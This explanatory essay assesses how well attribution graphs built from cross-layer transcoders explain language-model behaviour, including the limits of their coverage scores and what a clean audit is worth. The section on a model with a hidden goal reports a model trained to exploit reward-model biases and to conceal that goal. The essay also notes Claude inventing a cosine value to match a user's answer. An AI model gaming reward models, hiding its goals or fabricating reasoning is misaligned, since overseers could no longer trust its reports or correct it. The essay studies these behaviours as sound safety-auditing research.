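Ameisen and colleagues got the 50% figure by replacing every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with features from their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), running the result without error terms, and checking how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. This is a hard test because an error in one layer changes what every later layer receives. Attribution graphs use the local replacement model instead, which always matches the original, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half of all graphs are right.

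The test prompts came from random passages in a public collection of text. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This makes the test harder by excluding near-certain tokens, which the replacement model would probably match more often. But it also excludes the original model's mistakes, which probably makes the test easier. When a model is wrong, its top candidates are often close in probability, so a small error in the replacement model could change the top choice. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be above or below 50%.

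Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the same approach in *Cross-Layer TopK* when they scored graphs for a newer model, keeping only tokens that were rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. This rule excludes cases like the Aunt Sally prompt, where the model repeats an earlier word, so we can learn little from the average scores about how well graphs do in those cases.

### Scores for the influence in a graph

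The replacement score of 0.61 and completeness score of 0.80 are for a single graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt, while completeness also gives credit for partly explained paths. Ameisen and colleagues present this graph and a lower-scoring one made with per-layer transcoders as representative examples, and chart the averages over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a cross-layer transcoder raised the averages most. Adding features also raised them, but with diminishing returns.

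Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and averaged each one's scores over the same 100 prompts. The average replacement scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.62, and the average completeness scores from 0.89 to 0.90. The best CLT used exactly 360 features per token but could divide them freely among the layers, which let it use more of them in layers that are hard to reconstruct.

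A less accurate transcoder can have a higher replacement score. The CLT with the same kind of threshold as Anthropic's left 32% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, the most of the four, yet it had the second-highest score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths through the graph. The extra features also give a researcher more to examine.

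The errors were also uneven across layers. A CLT with the same number of features at every layer missed 5–12% of the variation in the first few layers and under 4% in the last, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting features be redistributed between layers lowered the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. In Claude's graphs, features for abstract concepts and intermediate steps mostly lie between the early and late layers. If Qwen is similar, its transcoders are least accurate where an intermediate step such as Texas would appear, and an average over the whole graph doesn't show this.

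For the much smaller GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They don't describe the prompts used in their evaluation, so it is hard to tell whether their CLTs are better. Llama-3.2-1B also has only 16 layers, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter a path.

### What the simplified diagrams leave out

Most readers know the findings from simplified diagrams with a handful of labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score these diagrams, which omit whatever the algorithm pruned and whatever the researcher then judged uninteresting. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the two-step explanation leaves out a late feature, noticed by Lindsey and colleagues, that makes "Austin" *less* likely just when the model is about to output it. They often see such features and suspect that these regulate the model's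 confidence, but they aren't sure.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Gemma-2-2B, an open model. Patel and colleagues counted an average of about 34 grouped features in 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand, whereas a graph pruned at the setting they used has around 585 features. The grouped features may still carry a much larger share of the influence than their share of the feature count. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an average completeness of 0.89 for its automatically grouped graphs, across 82 entities in four subject areas, but those graphs can include far more features. Neither result measures the coverage of Anthropic's diagrams of Claude, but the hand-made groups suggest that a diagram small enough to take in at a glance leaves out most of the features in even a pruned graph.

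### Why the figures can't be combined

The shares can't be meaningfully multiplied into an overall figure, which would be about 8% (a quarter of prompts, times half of next tokens, times 61% of influence). Each share would have to be a fraction of the one before it, but the 25% is for Claude and the other two are for a different model. Multiplying them would also count some failures twice, because a graph full of errors is one reason the researchers would have found a prompt unsatisfying.

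A replacement score doesn't account for whether each effect supports or opposes the answer, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the features alone would produce the right answer 61% of the time or give it 61% of its original probability.

One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, describes an attempt to improve transcoders for GPT-2 by training them further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's more closely. The difference between the predictions, on a scale where 0 means identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. That drop is small, and the researchers thought a different balance in training might have avoided it. Still, reporting only the improved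 predictions would have given the impression that the graphs had improved too.

### When a complete graph is wrong or unreadable

Even if a graph had no errors, its features could reach the answer by steps that the model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT could reproduce its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function from the model's, which would show up only on unfamiliar text. They hoped to reduce this risk by making the CLT match the original model at every layer, not just at the output.

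Matching a model's activations between layers doesn't show that a transcoder computes each layer's output the way the model does. The hope that it would is reasonable. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same program. Olah uses this comparison and explains that it fails for transcoders, because they replace the computation within a layer, which the match doesn't check. His transcoder for absolute values matched the layer's output but produced it in a different way.

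Something similar may happen in real language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, found preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When two graphs differ this sharply, at least one must be misleading, and a researcher can't tell which from their scores.

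A graph can also be right about one prompt, such as 57 + 39, but miss the model's general method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Graphs of addition instead contain table entries such as "6 plus 9". As the joint review explains, transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. The review compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run.

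It is also easy to get a high score by making the graph too large to read. A graph of every neuron scores perfectly but is unreadable, so a coverage score means little unless the researcher also gives the size of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this conflict between coverage and readability is fundamental. Their most consistent finding was that even simple answers have very complex causes, and describing those causes faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

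### The missing success rate

The most useful figure would be how often an explanation based on a graph passes a test on the original model. To measure this, researchers would draw prompts at random, build a graph for each, write down an explanation and test it. None of the studies discussed here does this.

We don't know whether newer transcoders have improved on the original 25%. Patel and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They report 97 successes on 100 questions about capitals, but for a step that researchers already knew to look for. They also searched 1,000 Wikipedia passages, filtered out easy next words and reviewed ten graphs chosen because they were likely to be interesting. Two of the ten were interesting, but because of this selection, that isn't a success rate either. The joint review counted over 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia by 2025, but not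 how many led to a confirmed explanation.

### A model with a hidden goal

Partial coverage can still help a safety auditor if it includes the part of the model that causes the problem. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers and may have biases. Marks and colleagues gave the language model invented documents about a study that had found a list of such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit others on the list that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Marks and colleagues also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal this goal when asked.

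Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the invented documents but no conversations. In such text, one feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one of the same questions, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations, but in at most 3% of the versions without the format.

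A feature that is active in every conversation can't show when the goal affects an answer, so the researchers built graphs for three biased replies.

In one example, the model wrote a short poem and then added a rhyming verse about the poem itself, a habit its training had never directly rewarded. The bias features combined with poetry features to promote adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

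In another reply, the model listed top law schools and then changed the subject. In 50 samples, it told the user to call emergency services 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

The last case was different. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Its training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes, and in the graph, ordinary recipe features promoted the word more strongly than the bias features did. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who saw only that experiment might have concluded that the hidden goal was the main cause, but the graph suggests that the model had mostly learned to add chocolate out of habit.

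These results are good evidence that graphs can connect a hidden goal to particular answers. They don't show that an auditor would have found the goal, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew what it was. The CLT's training text also included documents describing the biases, which probably made the main feature easier to learn and label. An auditor of an ordinary model may have no such documents. Looking for features tied to the conversation format, whatever the subject, is more widely applicable. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this could reveal a model's most ingrained traits.

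### What a clean audit is worth

A confirmed mechanism is evidence even if the graph leaves out a great deal. When Claude made up a cosine value to reach the user's answer, one graph and a few interventions were enough to show that it had worked backwards from that answer. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

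A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a dangerous flaw, and let $d$ be the chance that the audit would find the flaw if it existed. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose the prior probability of a flaw, $p$, is 10%. If an audit that detects 95% of flaws finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If the audit detects only 30% of flaws, the probability falls only to about 7.2%. These numbers are invented, and the coverage figures don't supply a real value for the detection rate $d$. A replacement score of 0.6 doesn't mean an auditor has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, because the flaw may lie in the part that the graph leaves out.

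Tracing more prompts is of limited help because the graphs can all miss a flaw for the same reason. If each graph had an independent 30% chance of showing the flaw, the chance that ten graphs would all miss it would be only about 3%. But if the flaw depends on how the model computes which tokens to attend to, or on features that stay inactive, all ten are likely to miss it.

Anthropic has nevertheless begun to use attribution graphs when it assesses new models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, lists them among the interpretability methods the company "experimented with" in its alignment assessment. That assessment also investigated behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Graphs are most useful to an auditor after a test for such behaviour has turned up a suspicious answer,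 because the auditor then knows which prompt and token to trace.
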